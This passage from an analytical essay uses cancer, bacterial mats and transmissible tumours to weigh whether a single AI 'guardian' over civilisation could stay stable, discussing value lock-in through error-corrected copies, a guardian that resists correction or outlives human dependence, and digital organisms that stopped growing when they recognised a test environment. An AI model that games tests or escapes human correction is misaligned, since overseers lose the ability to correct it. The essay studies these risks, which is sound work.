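That survival is weak evidence of improvement, since copying survivors would keep a population going for a while even if no line improved. Better evidence came from competing the evolved lines and their ancestors against the same marked strain. The evolved lines left more new mats than the ancestors did, but their mats contained fewer cells. Selection among lines prevailed even though cells divided about once an hour and lines reproduced every nine days, which gave selection among cells roughly 200 generations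 to act for each generation of lines.

The fittest line had acquired a mutation in a gene for repairing DNA. As a result, a short run of repeated DNA letters in another gene often gained or lost a letter, which switched glue production off and on. The mutation arose in one line and spread to all eight vials of its population. The groups had evolved to produce cheaters on schedule instead of suppressing them.

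In a control experiment the researchers discarded the smooth cells and founded each new vial with wrinkly ones. Lines improved here too, but their cells also grew faster, which was enough to explain the improvement. Fewer of the evolved mats produced smooth cells, and those that did were slower to do so, which Hammerschmidt and colleagues took as a hint that suppression of cheaters had begun to evolve. This treatment is closer to what a guardian would do, but it also relied on replacing failed lines.

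Replacement works only if the wholes stay separate. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, compared lines that never mixed with lines whose smooth cells competed with one another before founding new mats. Mixing favoured traits that made cells grow faster at the expense of the groups. When lines stay separate, selection among them can build elaborate traits. In later work, lines that had to keep switching evolved a DNA site that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as in the original, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*.

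The result most relevant to a guardian comes from a follow-up in which few groups died. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) ran 48 copies of the line with the switch through ten more generations in vials of the same size. Half of the founding lines survived to the end, but performance got worse after the third generation. Mats became less durable, and switching became less reliable. Doulcier and colleagues think this probably happened because, with so few deaths, selection acted mainly within lines and eroded the traits that helped the lines.

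They also grew the same line in vials about twice as wide, where mats collapsed far more often. In the first cycle, 40 of 96 mats failed in wide vials, compared with 3 of 96 in standard ones. These counts include lines with and without the switch. In the wide vials, every evolved line they tested that had the switch did better than the founder.

The contrast fits the idea that wholes stay well ordered only while badly ordered ones keep dying, but either of two facts about the founder could explain the decline without any contest between cells and lines. The founder was already close to the best possible in standard vials, so most changes could only harm it. It also mutated unusually fast, and its descendants each carried about 150 new mutations by the end. The lines in wide vials mutated just as fast and still improved, but they had more room to improve.

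In all these experiments the researchers acted as a scaffold in Rainey's sense. *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality* (2019), by Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey, models cells that live on scattered patches of food and periodically spread to new ones. If the intervals between spreading are short, fast-growing cells win. If they are long, fast-growing cells exhaust their patch before they can spread, so patches of slower-growing cells send out more colonists. Slower growth is an advantage only because there are other patches to colonise. If all the cells shared one patch, the fast growers would take it over however long the interval, and the patch would then be empty.

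### Parts that cannot go back

A whole might hold together without rivals if its parts had lost the ability to live apart. In 2014 Eric Libby and William Ratcliff described a ratchet that could cause this, in which cells accumulate traits that are useful in a group but harmful to a cell on its own. They drew partly on Ratcliff's work with yeast, in which he and his colleagues had produced strains that grow in clumps by repeatedly keeping the yeast that sank fastest. The clumps then evolved a higher rate of cell suicide. This gives a clump more offspring, because dead cells make weak points where it can break, but it only harms a cell living alone.

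Suppose a cell that went back to living alone would at first do 10 per cent better than one in a clump, and that each ratchet trait makes a solitary cell do 5 per cent worse. After one trait, the solitary cell's advantage falls to 4.5 per cent. After two it is gone, and after three the solitary cell does about 6 per cent worse than one in the clump.

Some of the parts' dependence on the whole can evolve without competition among wholes. A part that receives something from its neighbours no longer needs its own gene for making it, so mutations that break the gene do the part no harm and can accumulate. Mitochondria probably lost some of their genes in this way. The parts of a civilisation without rivals could therefore become steadily more dependent on it, as the parts of a body did.

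But a ratchet that prevents parts from leaving does not stop them from cheating. Honeybee workers cannot found colonies of their own, yet they lay eggs in large numbers when policing stops, and the colony then dies rather than dissolving into solitary bees. Similarly, people who had lived under a guardian for centuries, without armies or any experience of settling disputes between countries, might find it very hard to do without one. This dependence could keep a guardian in place for a long time, whether it policed well or badly.

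### Lasting by luck

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle has asked whether something that never reproduces could still become better at surviving. His example is Gaia, the hypothesis of James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis that living things together keep the Earth fit for life. Doolittle objected in 1981 that natural selection could not have produced such a system, because the Earth is a population of one. In a 2014 paper he was more sympathetic, suggesting that selection might act through survival alone. The longer something survives, the more time it has to acquire, by chance, a feature that helps it survive longer, which in turn gives it more time to acquire another.

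The argument works best for a large number of cases. Suppose life on each of 1,000 planets has a 10 per cent chance of dying out in any given period. Each time it survives a period, it has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring some feature that makes it permanent. Life eventually becomes permanent on about 470 planets and dies out on the rest. An observer much later would find life only on the planets where it had become permanent. At the start, though, each planet had slightly worse than even odds of keeping its life, and a guardian would have only one attempt.

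The *Pseudomonas* lines without the switch show that a record of survival can be misleading. In one population, seven of the eight lines failed at the fifth generation. The survivor had eleven living descendants by the end, but Doulcier and colleagues think this may have been largely luck, since they found no clear evidence that lines in that treatment had improved. Some other populations got through several generations and then lost all eight lines at once, perhaps because earlier mutations had used up the remaining ways of switching. The survivor also succeeded partly because its competitors left empty vials for it to fill, and a guardian without rivals would not have that advantage.

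Unlike Gaia, a guardian could look for its own weaknesses instead of relying on chance to correct them. Whether it kept looking would depend on its goals, so the next question is whether those goals could stay the same.

### Exact copies

Organisms make copying errors that selection has to weed out, but computers can correct theirs. Suppose a guardian stores several copies of its goals, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in any year. Every year the guardian compares the copies and restores them all to the majority version. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million years on average. With seven, the chance of even one such error in that time is only about 1 in 29,000, as long as the copies fail independently.

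Besides preventing accidents, exact copying would stop selection from favouring one version of the guardian over another, because selection needs differences to act on. A guardian made of identical copies would therefore avoid the internal competition that weakened the bacterial mats, even if it had no rivals.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman developed this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They conclude that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values almost perfectly, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years. Besides error correction, they suggest storing earlier minds, which an institution could consult when unsure what its founding values implied. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill also argues that rulers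 might live indefinitely as software and choose what their successors value, which would remove two of the most common sources of change in human institutions.

Bostrom had proposed something similar for a singleton that spreads through space. Every group of settlers would have a basic desire to obey the singleton's fundamental laws, one of which would require them to give their offspring the same desire. The checks on reproduction would become stricter as technology improved, so that the probability of defection approached zero. If that probability were 1 per cent in the first century and halved in every century after that, the chance of defection ever happening would be about 2 per cent, but if it stayed at 1 per cent, defection would be certain in the end.

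Copying protects only what someone has written down. If the makers got the goals slightly wrong, error correction would preserve the mistake. A guardian that has to deal with new kinds of offender must also learn, and learning changes the system that the copies are supposed to keep constant. Bostrom doubts that anyone could fully predict those changes.

For individual minds, he suggests a "safety pact", in which someone authorises trusted agents, or an earlier copy of themselves, to reverse any change they would not have approved of beforehand. A guardian could use its original version in this way, but the original would have to judge situations it had never met. If it were updated to understand them, it could drift too, and if it were not, it might reject sensible changes or miss harmful ones. Stored copies can probably guard against accidental damage indefinitely, but it is much less clear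 that they can guard against a long series of changes that each look reasonable.

### What happened to human enforcers

Human institutions have also tried to fix their purposes permanently, and they have mostly failed. The North African historian Ibn Khaldun explained one kind of failure in his *Muqaddimah* of 1377. He thought a group's power came from *asabiyya*, the solidarity of people who depend on one another. Desert tribes had a great deal of it and so could conquer cities. But the new ruler would push aside the kinsmen who had helped him, since they could also replace him, and hire clients and mercenaries instead. His grandchildren grew up in luxury and could not defend themselves, and another tribe took over. Ibn Khaldun thought a dynasty lasted about three generations of forty years each.

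Peter Turchin turned this into a mathematical model in *Historical Dynamics* (2003). In his version, solidarity grows among people who live near a frontier with a very different culture, and fades in the interior. As an empire expands, a smaller share of its territory lies near a frontier, so average solidarity falls until the empire can no longer hold together. A state that covered the planet would have no frontier, so if the model were right, the state's solidarity would only fall.

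The history is less regular than either account suggests. The Ottoman dynasty lasted about six centuries, although some of its enforcers decayed. The Janissaries, its elite infantry, were at first recruited as boys from Christian families and forbidden to marry, so that they would have no heirs to favour. By the late sixteenth century they could marry and enrol their sons. They became a hereditary interest group, killed a sultan in 1622 and resisted reform until another sultan destroyed them in 1826.

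Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is perhaps the best counterexample. From 1638 until American warships arrived in 1853, the shoguns fought no major war at home or abroad. They required the regional lords to spend alternate years in the capital and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Conflict stayed suppressed for about eight generations with hardly any outside pressure. The regime fell within fifteen years of the warships' arrival, which suggests it had remained good at controlling its lords but had little ability to handle other problems.

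How far these cases apply to an AI guardian depends on why rulers decay. If they decay because each generation grows up without the experience that formed the founders, exact copying removes the cause, since a copy needs no upbringing. A copied guardian would also have no sons to enrol. But if decay comes from the absence of any threat, it might still affect the people who supervised, maintained or advised the guardian, and they would have the usual reasons to bend its rules in their own favour. The guardian would be fully protected from them only if nobody could change it, and then nobody could correct it either.

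### What would settle it

The *Pseudomonas* system could provide a cleaner test than the ones so far. Researchers could start with a line that mutates at the normal rate and still has room to improve. In half of the vials, they would replace each failed line with a copy of a competitor, as before. In the other half, they would restart each failed line from its own frozen sample of the previous generation, so that no line ever replaced another. If only the second set lost its ability to complete the life cycle, this would show that selection among wholes maintains order. If both sets kept that ability equally well, a population of one would be in less danger than the models imply.

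Historians could compare courts, police forces and tax offices that faced outside competition with similar ones that did not, and measure how quickly corruption grew in each. Such cases never match fully, but the comparison would show whether Japan was an exception.

Evidence about goal preservation would have to come from AI systems themselves. Developers could let many copies learn from different experiences for a long time, then test whether their goals still matched the stored original. Even if a thousand independent copies ran for a year without a failure, the data would still be compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent a year, which would give a guardian even odds of failing within about 230 years. Copies of one system are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger. To rule out failure over thousands of years, people would need to understand why the goals stayed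 the same, as they understand why error-correcting codes preserve data.

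## Cancer and other cheaters that policing does not remove

Natural selection among competing animals has been improving the policing of their cells for more than half a billion years, but even this strict policing limits cheaters without eliminating them. About one person in five will develop cancer, and it kills one man in nine and one woman in thirteen (American Cancer Society, 2026). The risk is higher in rich countries, where more people reach old age and doctors find more tumours. In the United States, the American Cancer Society's *Lifetime Probability of Developing (2019, 2021-2022) or Dying (2021-2023) from Cancer, US* (2026) puts the lifetime risk of developing cancer at 39.2 per cent for men and 38.7 per cent for women.

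### Selection among the cells of a body

Each time a cell divides, it may make errors in copying its DNA. Most of these mutations do nothing, but some make a cell divide a little more often than its neighbours or die a little less readily. Its descendants, called a clone, then take up a growing share of the tissue. In 1976 the cancer researcher Peter Nowell described cancer as this kind of evolution.

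Clonal growth explains how one cell can acquire several rare mutations. Suppose a cancer requires three, and any given cell has a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring each. The chance that a cell acquires all three is one in 10^18, and a human body has only about 3 × 10^13 cells, so without clonal growth the cancer would almost never occur. But if the first mutation lets its cell grow into a clone of ten million, about ten cells in that clone will acquire the second. If one of those grows into a clone of the same size, about ten of its cells will acquire the third.

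The immune system then selects among the mutant cells. In 2001 Robert Schreiber and colleagues gave a cancer-causing chemical to normal mice and to mice without lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognise abnormal cells. The mice without lymphocytes developed more tumours. The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into healthy mice. All the tumours from normal mice grew, but the healthy mice rejected about 40 per cent of those from mice without lymphocytes. Tumours in normal mice grow from cells that the lymphocytes failed to remove, so another mouse's lymphocytes tend to miss them too. Schreiber calls this process immunoediting.

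Sometimes the immune system restrains a cancer for years without eliminating it. In 2003 Scottish doctors reported that two people had developed melanoma, a skin cancer, after receiving kidneys from the same donor. Surgeons had treated the donor for melanoma sixteen years before the transplants and believed the treatment had worked. The donor's immune system had probably restrained the remaining cancer cells, which could then grow in the recipients because anti-rejection drugs suppressed their immune systems.

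Most cancer deaths occur after cells have spread from the original tumour and formed new ones elsewhere in the body. Plants and fungi seem to suffer fewer harmful cancers than animals. The reason is unknown, but Ågren and colleagues suggest that rigid cell walls, which keep cells from moving, may help. If so, restricting cheaters' movement may be a useful substitute for finding them all.

### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

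In 2015 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues looked for the early stages of cancer in healthy skin by sequencing 74 genes known to contribute to cancer. They used 234 small samples of eyelid skin that surgeons had removed from four people aged 55 to 73. Between 18 and 32 per cent of the cells carried a mutation that had helped their clone to grow. The skin had about 140 such mutations per square centimetre, yet it worked normally.

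Eyelids get a lot of sun, which damages DNA, so the group next examined the oesophagus, using tissue from nine donors aged 20 to 75. It found mutant clones there too, and they spread with age. In the middle-aged and older donors, 12 to 80 per cent of cells had a mutation in the gene *NOTCH1*, and 2 to 37 per cent had one in *TP53*, a gene that helps to trigger cell suicide.

Thirteen donors are a small sample, but the results show that mutant clones can spread widely without causing cancer. Mutations in *NOTCH1* were several times as common in healthy oesophagus as in oesophageal cancers, so they seem to help a clone spread without making it dangerous, and may even protect against cancer. In later mouse experiments by Phil Jones and colleagues, mutant clones in the oesophagus crowded out most of the tiny tumours that a chemical had started.

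Most of these clones are hardly cheaters, because the tissue they take over still works. A body that killed every cell whose lineage had spread through mutation would destroy much of an old person's oesophagus. A guardian would face a similar problem, since people and firms often gain at their neighbours' expense without harming society as a whole. It would have to identify the dangerous cases, which in the oesophagus is hard even for researchers who can sequence every gene.

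### Do larger animals get more cancer?

Larger bodies produce more cheating cells, so large animals should get far more cancer than small ones. *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025) illustrates this with a risk of one in a million per cell, which gives an animal with 10,000 cells a 1 per cent chance of cancer and one with three million cells a 95 per cent chance. Humans have about ten million times as many cells as the larger animal.

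Lifespan should matter even more. For many cancers the risk rises with roughly the sixth power of age, according to Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, so doubling the lifespan multiplies the risk by 64. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so our risk should be 1,000 × 30^6, or about 730 billion, times theirs. In fact the two rates are similar. The British epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out this mismatch in the 1970s, and biologists call it Peto's paradox. The expected pattern does appear within a species. Larger people and dogs get more cancer than smaller ones, according to *Cancer risk across mammals*.

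The usual explanation is that larger species evolved stricter controls, and elephants are the standard example. In *Potential Mechanisms for Cancer Resistance in Elephants*, Abegglen, Caulin and colleagues (2015) estimated from records of 644 deaths that about 4.8 per cent of captive elephants die of cancer, compared with 11 to 25 per cent of people. The African elephant genome has at least 20 copies of *TP53*, while the human genome has one. The researchers also exposed white blood cells to radiation and counted how many died by programmed cell death.

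| Source of the cells | Working versions of *TP53* per cell | Cells that killed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome, who have a lifetime cancer risk above 90 per cent | 1 | 2.7% |
| Healthy people | 2 | 7.2% |
| African elephant | up to 40 | 14.6% |

The elephant figure comes from a single animal, tested three times. It is also unclear how many of the extra copies do anything, but at least one does. Preston, Rogers and colleagues put it into human cancer cells, and the cells died (*Elephant TP53-RETROGENE 9 induces transcription-independent apoptosis at the mitochondria*, 2023). Mel Greaves, a British cancer biologist, told Scientific American that *TP53* could not be the whole explanation, because large animals also have slower metabolisms and their cells divide less often (*How Elephants Stay Cancer-Free*, 2015).

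Modestly stricter controls can offset a much larger body. Abegglen and colleagues calculated that an elephant, with 100 times as many cells as a person, could make up the difference if its cells mutated 2.17 times more slowly. That would be enough because the reductions multiply. If a cancer needs six mutations and each becomes 2.17 times less likely, the chance of getting all six falls about a hundredfold. Long-lived species do seem to mutate more slowly. According to *From mice to humans*, a study of gut cells in 16 mammals found similar numbers of mutations at the end of life, however long the animals lived. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, explain that the bowhead whale, which can live for two centuries, relies on unusually good maintenance of its DNA.

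Several recent papers dispute that the paradox exists. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared 263 species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* and found that larger ones get more cancer. However, birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly got less cancer than others of the same size. For the Asian elephant, this history is associated with a 56 per cent lower predicted rate, which is what they would expect for an animal a tenth of its size, such as a tiger.

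Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto predicted that risk should rise in proportion to the number of cells and never claimed that size makes no difference, so the paradox remains if the rise is modest. Simons makes the same point with Butler and colleagues' own figures, in which cancer rises from about 2.5 to 7 per cent while body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. Compton and colleagues also object that a lineage that shrank quickly would count as one that changed size quickly, although its cancer controls could be left over from larger ancestors.

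The data are too thin to settle the details. Lynch counts five studies that used four methods and reached two opposite conclusions. Estimates of how many Asian elephants have malignant tumours run from 0.4 to 14.6 per cent. Many species have only 20 to 40 post-mortem examinations. If a tenth of a species gets cancer, a sample of 20 will contain no cases about one time in eight. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the main datasets and found that malignant tumours are more common in larger mammals but deaths from cancer are less common, both with wide uncertainty.

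Still, both sides agree that large animals have stricter policing than small ones, which keeps cancer far below what their size would otherwise produce. But large animals evolved their size over many generations in which poorly policed animals left fewer offspring, while a guardian over billions of people would have to begin at full size.

### Cheaters that outlive their host

Almost every cancer dies with the body it came from. A few lineages have outlived that body by spreading from one animal to another, and *Autogenic transitions in individuality* counts these as new Darwinian populations that arose from the tissues of their hosts.

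| Cheater | Age | Toll | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venereal tumour of dogs | 4,000 to 8,500 years | Found worldwide, seldom fatal | Immune system often clears it |
| Facial tumours of Tasmanian devils (two lineages) | Began about 1986 and 2011 | Devils fell from about 53,000 to 17,000 between 1996 and 2020 | A few recoveries; signs of genetic change |
| Blood cancer of soft-shell clams | More than 200 years | Some outbreaks kill most clams in a bed | Little known |
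| Clone of Cape honeybee workers | Since 1990 | Tens of thousands of hives | Little in the colonies it invades |

The dog tumour spreads during mating, so one that leaves the dog alive and mating has more chances to spread. Every case descends from the cells of one animal that probably lived in Asia. In 2019 Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues sequenced tumours from 546 dogs and found signs of selection early in the lineage's history but hardly any since. The tumour has also taken in mitochondria from its hosts at least five times, perhaps because its own had accumulated harmful mutations.

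The devils' tumours are much deadlier. Devils bite one another's faces when they fight and mate, which transfers the cells, and an infected animal usually dies within a year. In 2016 Brendan Epstein and colleagues compared devils from before and after the disease arrived in three places. In all three, two regions of the genome that contain genes related to immunity and cancer had changed within four to six generations. A 2020 analysis concluded that the epidemic had slowed enough for devils to coexist with it, but in 2024 Maximilian Stammnitz and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no evidence of this. Resistance is probably evolving, but the disease has killed most of the population.

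In bivalves, the cancer cells drift through seawater. One lineage has crossed from the pullet shell clam to the golden carpet shell clam, which now carries it. The pullet shell clam seems to have become resistant.

The Cape honeybee clone is a cheater of the same type among insects. Cape workers destroy one another's eggs in their own colonies. In 1990 beekeepers moved Cape hives north into the range of another subspecies, and the descendants of a single Cape worker have been invading that subspecies' colonies ever since. Workers of this clone produce scents like a queen's, and their eggs survive policing much better than the host workers' eggs do. Each egg becomes another copy of the worker that laid it, and the copies lay eggs and do little work. The queen dies, the colony collapses, and the parasites move on to the next. The biologist Benjamin Oldroyd has called this a social cancer.

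All of these lineages needed a way to spread, whether through bites, mating, seawater or beekeepers' lorries. The bee clone did little harm until people connected two bee populations that had evolved separately. A civilisation under one guardian would be connected throughout, so a cheater that got past the guardian in one place could probably get past it everywhere.

Self-copying transposons spread through ordinary reproduction and only occasionally cross between species. The P element that spread through one fruit fly species in the last century has recently entered a second, *Drosophila simulans*, where it causes sterility. According to Ågren and colleagues, several strains already seem able to silence it. Suppression can also fail over long periods. The alpine plant *Arabis alpina* seems to have lost effective control of one type of transposon, and its transposon-derived DNA now exceeds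 the entire genome of some related species. The plant has survived, so a whole can sometimes carry a large load of cheaters for a long time.

### When the police fail

Immune cells can become cheaters themselves. Leukaemia, lymphoma and myeloma are cancers of blood and immune cells, and together they affect about 5 per cent of American men and 4 per cent of American women, based on adding the American Cancer Society's separate figures. More than one in ten people over 70 have a large clone of mutant cells in their blood, although few of these clones become cancers.

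The abilities that make lymphocytes good police also make them dangerous. They travel throughout the body and multiply quickly when they recognise a threat. They also cut and rejoin their own DNA to produce a huge variety of receptors for recognising targets, and a misplaced cut can start a lymphoma. The enzyme that does the cutting descends from a transposon that was once a cheater.

Policing also fails in a different way when lymphocytes attack healthy tissue, causing autoimmune diseases such as type 1 diabetes and multiple sclerosis. A 2023 study of 22 million people's health records in Britain found that about one in ten had at least one of 19 such diseases. Because lymphocytes' receptors arise largely at random, some inevitably fit the body's own molecules. The body destroys most of the lymphocytes that carry these receptors, and other lymphocytes, called regulatory T cells, restrain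 the rest. Boys born without working regulatory T cells usually die in early childhood unless treated.

Stricter policing of cancer makes these attacks more common. Some of the most effective new cancer drugs block the signals that restrain lymphocytes. In a large trial for advanced melanoma, median survival was about six years for patients who received two such drugs together and less than two years for those who received only the older one. But more than half of the patients who received both had severe side effects, mostly because their lymphocytes attacked healthy organs.

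A guardian would face the same choice between missing cheaters and punishing the innocent. Suppose it watched eight billion people, 1,000 of whom were planning a catastrophe. If it detected 99 per cent of them and wrongly accused only one innocent person in a million, it would accuse 990 guilty people and about 8,000 innocent ones. It could investigate further before acting, as courts do, but an attack that took only minutes would leave no time for that.

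### Rules that cheaters learn to evade

The history of cancer and transposons suggests that cheaters eventually get around any fixed rule. About 12.5 million years ago, for example, a family of transposons in the ancestors of apes lost the short stretch of DNA that a suppressor protein attached to, and then spread again.

How quickly a rule fails depends on how many cheaters there are and how many changes they need to evade it. A tumour of one cubic centimetre has about a billion cells. If one cell in ten million resists a drug, about 100 cells survive and regrow the tumour. Adding a second drug that works differently, with the same rate of resistance, leaves only one chance in 100,000 that any cell resists both. Doctors learned to cure most childhood leukaemia by combining drugs this way. The calculation fails if a single mutation protects against both drugs, as some do.

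Harsh policing can also help the worst cheaters by removing their competitors. In a trial for advanced prostate cancer, Robert Gatenby and colleagues stopped treatment whenever a marker of the tumour's size had fallen by half, so that cells sensitive to the drug survived and competed with resistant ones. The cancer took a median of about 33 months to progress, compared with 14 months in similar patients treated continuously. Each group had fewer than 20 men, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

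A guardian faces the greatest danger from cheaters that exist in large numbers and copy whatever works, such as self-replicating programs. Charles Ofria's mutants, which stopped growing whenever they recognised his test environment, are a small example. Someone planning a single attack has no such population to draw on, although people do learn from others' failures. A guardian could revise its rules, but it would have to notice each evasion in time. Immunoediting shows why this is hard, since the cheaters that remain are the ones that detection has missed.

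### Starting again from one cell

Bodies can tolerate imperfect policing because they reproduce. Each child starts from a single cell, so policing has to last only long enough for the body to raise its offspring. In the United States, 88 per cent of people newly diagnosed with cancer are 50 or older, according to the American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026*. Selection has done little to prevent cancers that come so late.

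The new start is not perfectly clean, because a child has about 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent inherited. Some come from cheating inside the testes. A few mutations make the cells that produce sperm multiply faster than their neighbours, so older fathers have more sperm that carry them. One such mutation causes Apert syndrome, in which the bones of the skull fuse too early. This mutation arises hundreds of times more often than its mutation rate alone would predict. But people with such severe disorders have few children, so these mutations do not build up over generations.

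A single civilisation gets no such fresh start. About 17.7 per cent of American men die of cancer. If a body faced that risk in each of fifty consecutive lifetimes, or roughly 4,000 years, its chance of avoiding death from cancer throughout would be about one in 17,000. This is only an analogy, and a civilisation's risk could be much lower or higher.

People could imitate part of the body's solution by keeping isolated settlements, or by storing an early version of the guardian and returning to it from time to time. Conservationists did something similar for the devils. From 2006 they built up healthy populations in zoos and enclosures, and they later released some of the animals on an island free of the disease. This worked because there were places the tumour had not reached. A guardian that went wrong could prevent anyone from creating such a place or restoring its earlier version.

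### The guardian as the cancer

Some writers compare superintelligence itself to cancer. They imagine a colony of microbes in which some cells propose to create a "super-cell", free of the growth limits that the others obey. Every cell has reason to fear that its rivals will create one first, and some hope to use a friendly super-cell against hostile ones. But the greatest advances in the history of life came from ordinary cells that kept their limits and organised themselves into bodies. On this view, people should improve their own cooperation instead of building something that outgrows them.

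The comparison with cancer works better as a warning about races than as a description of a guardian. Cancer cells are dangerous because they multiply, vary and compete, and a guardian that stayed a single system would do none of these. Leukaemia is a closer match because it begins in cells with a policing role, but it also depends on one lineage multiplying. The analogy fits best if a guardian made many copies of itself that began to differ, or if its developers chose successive versions by tests that rewarded gaining power.

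The argument also understates how much force ordinary cells use against cancer. Bodies rely on cooperation among cells, but they also kill damaged cells, including many that would have done no harm. An organised humanity without a guardian would still need ways to stop anyone who built a super-cell, though that power could stay spread among many people, as it is among many cells.

An ordinary tumour dies with its host, so it gains nothing in the long run by killing it. A transmissible tumour can survive by spreading to another host, and the devils' tumours are deadly partly because they have usually spread by the time the animal dies. A guardian that depended on people for power and repairs would be like an ordinary tumour, because its survival would depend on theirs, but a guardian whose machines met all its needs could survive without people.

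### What foresight could add

Natural selection cannot prepare for a cheater that has not appeared yet. The devils began to evolve resistance only after the tumour had killed most of them. People can act before a cancer appears. Researchers worked out that human papillomavirus causes cervical cancer, and the vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless part of the virus in advance. In Sweden, women vaccinated before the age of 17 had 88 per cent less cervical cancer than unvaccinated women. The American Cancer Society estimates that known and avoidable risks cause nearly half of all cancer deaths.

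This is probably the best reply to the biological pessimism. A guardian could simulate attacks, close weaknesses before anyone used them, and limit how many chances a cheater got, none of which evolution can do. But it would have to understand the cheaters, and the vaccine succeeded against a virus that scientists had studied for decades. Lung cancer shows that knowledge is not always enough, since tobacco still kills enormous numbers of people more than sixty years after doctors established the danger. A guardian could enforce rules based on what it knew, which is an argument in its favour, although many people would not want it to forbid smoking.

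Cheaters can also benefit from foresight. Geneticists have built artificial selfish genes, called gene drives, which could spread through mosquitoes and reduce malaria. Ågren and colleagues note that mutations that suppress such genes arise and spread easily, so an ordinary design is likely to fail. In 2018 Andrea Crisanti and colleagues avoided this by targeting a stretch of DNA that must stay almost unchanged for female mosquitoes to develop normally. In cages, the drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. No resistance spread, and the populations collapsed because the females could no longer reproduce. Mosquito genomes had been suppressing selfish genes for hundreds of millions of years, but nobody had designed those genes to target DNA that could hardly change.

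## What suppressing competition costs in adaptability

Andrea Crisanti's caged mosquitoes died out because no mutation resisting the gene drive spread in time. A population usually survives a new threat because some members already differ from the rest in a useful way, or soon will. Policing removes or restrains parts that behave differently, so it may make a whole safer from its own parts but less adaptable, meaning less able to produce and keep new solutions when conditions change.

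### Useful changes that die with the body

An animal that sets aside its egg and sperm cells early keeps selfish cell lineages out of the next generation, but it also keeps out useful mutations in other cells. For example, the *NOTCH1* clones that fill much of an older person's oesophagus may protect against cancer, but no child inherits them. Many plants separate their reproductive cells less strictly. A branch of a peach tree sometimes mutates and bears nectarines, and if the mutation reaches the cells that make pollen and eggs, the seeds can inherit it.

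Nobody has measured how many useful mutations animals lose in this way. The number is probably small, because a mutation that helps a gut cell multiply is more likely to start a tumour than to improve the whole animal.

The larger loss of adaptability probably comes from the size and long life that policing makes possible. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring in each generation. Among a billion well-fed bacteria that divide every hour, it spreads from one cell to half the population in about nine days. Among 400,000 elephants with a generation of 25 years, the same spread takes about 3,600 years. The mutation is also likely to arise sooner in the bacteria. About one bacterium in a thousand acquires a new mutation at each division, so in 14 hours a billion of them produce roughly as many mutations as there are possible single-letter changes in their DNA.

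In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. They have since passed 80,000 generations. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate. Citrate had been in every flask from the start, but *E. coli* normally cannot use it when oxygen is present.

### Mice with overactive p53

Policing can also weaken a body within its own lifetime. Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2002), in *p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes*, describe mice produced by a genetic experiment that went wrong. The p53 protein stops damaged cells from dividing or makes them self-destruct. In these mice, one of the two copies of the p53 gene had lost its first half, and the shortened copy seems to have made the normal copy more active.

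Of the 35 mice with overactive p53, two had a small lung tumour and none had a life-threatening one. Over 45 per cent of normal mice developed life-threatening tumours, as did over 80 per cent of mice with only one working copy of the gene.

But they died sooner, at a median of 96 weeks compared with 118 for normal mice, and the oldest reached 136 weeks instead of 164. By 18 months they were losing weight and developing hunched spines. By two years their bones had thinned, and their livers, spleens and kidneys had lost 25 to 40 per cent of their mass because they contained fewer cells. Wounds healed slowly. After receiving a drug that kills dividing cells in the bone marrow, the mice replaced their white blood cells more slowly. One explanation, according to *Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer*, is that too much cell death uses up the stem cells that renew tissues, although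 the evidence for this comes mostly from other kinds of mice.

The result is harder to interpret because the accident also deleted more than 20,000 letters of neighbouring DNA, including the nearest other gene, and because Tyner and colleagues could not find the shortened protein in the animals' tissues. However, a second line of mice with an altered p53 gene showed some of the same signs of ageing.

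Experiments on other mice suggest that constant p53 activity caused the harm. García-Cao, García-Cao and colleagues (2002), in *‘Super p53’ mice exhibit enhanced DNA damage response*, gave mice extra copies of the whole gene with its normal controls, so that the added p53 acted only when cells needed it. These mice resisted tumours and aged normally, but did not live longer than other mice. However, LabOnline's *Arf, Arf for super-p53* reports that mice with extra p53 and an extra copy of *Arf*, a gene that helps to activate p53, had a median lifespan 16 per cent longer than normal.

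These results favour a guardian with powerful enforcement that stays inactive until something goes wrong. It would have to recognise the problem, and a dangerous plan is much harder to recognise than a broken strand of DNA. A guardian that could not tell dangerous plans from harmless ones might have to restrict people all the time, as overactive p53 restricts cells.

### Competition that the body permits

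Large animals live among microbes that evolve far faster than they do, and they survive partly because they let one type of cell evolve too. B cells, the white blood cells that produce antibodies, are the only mammalian cells known to go through somatic hypermutation, in which cells rapidly mutate their own antibody genes, according to *Regulation of germinal center B‐cell differentiation*.

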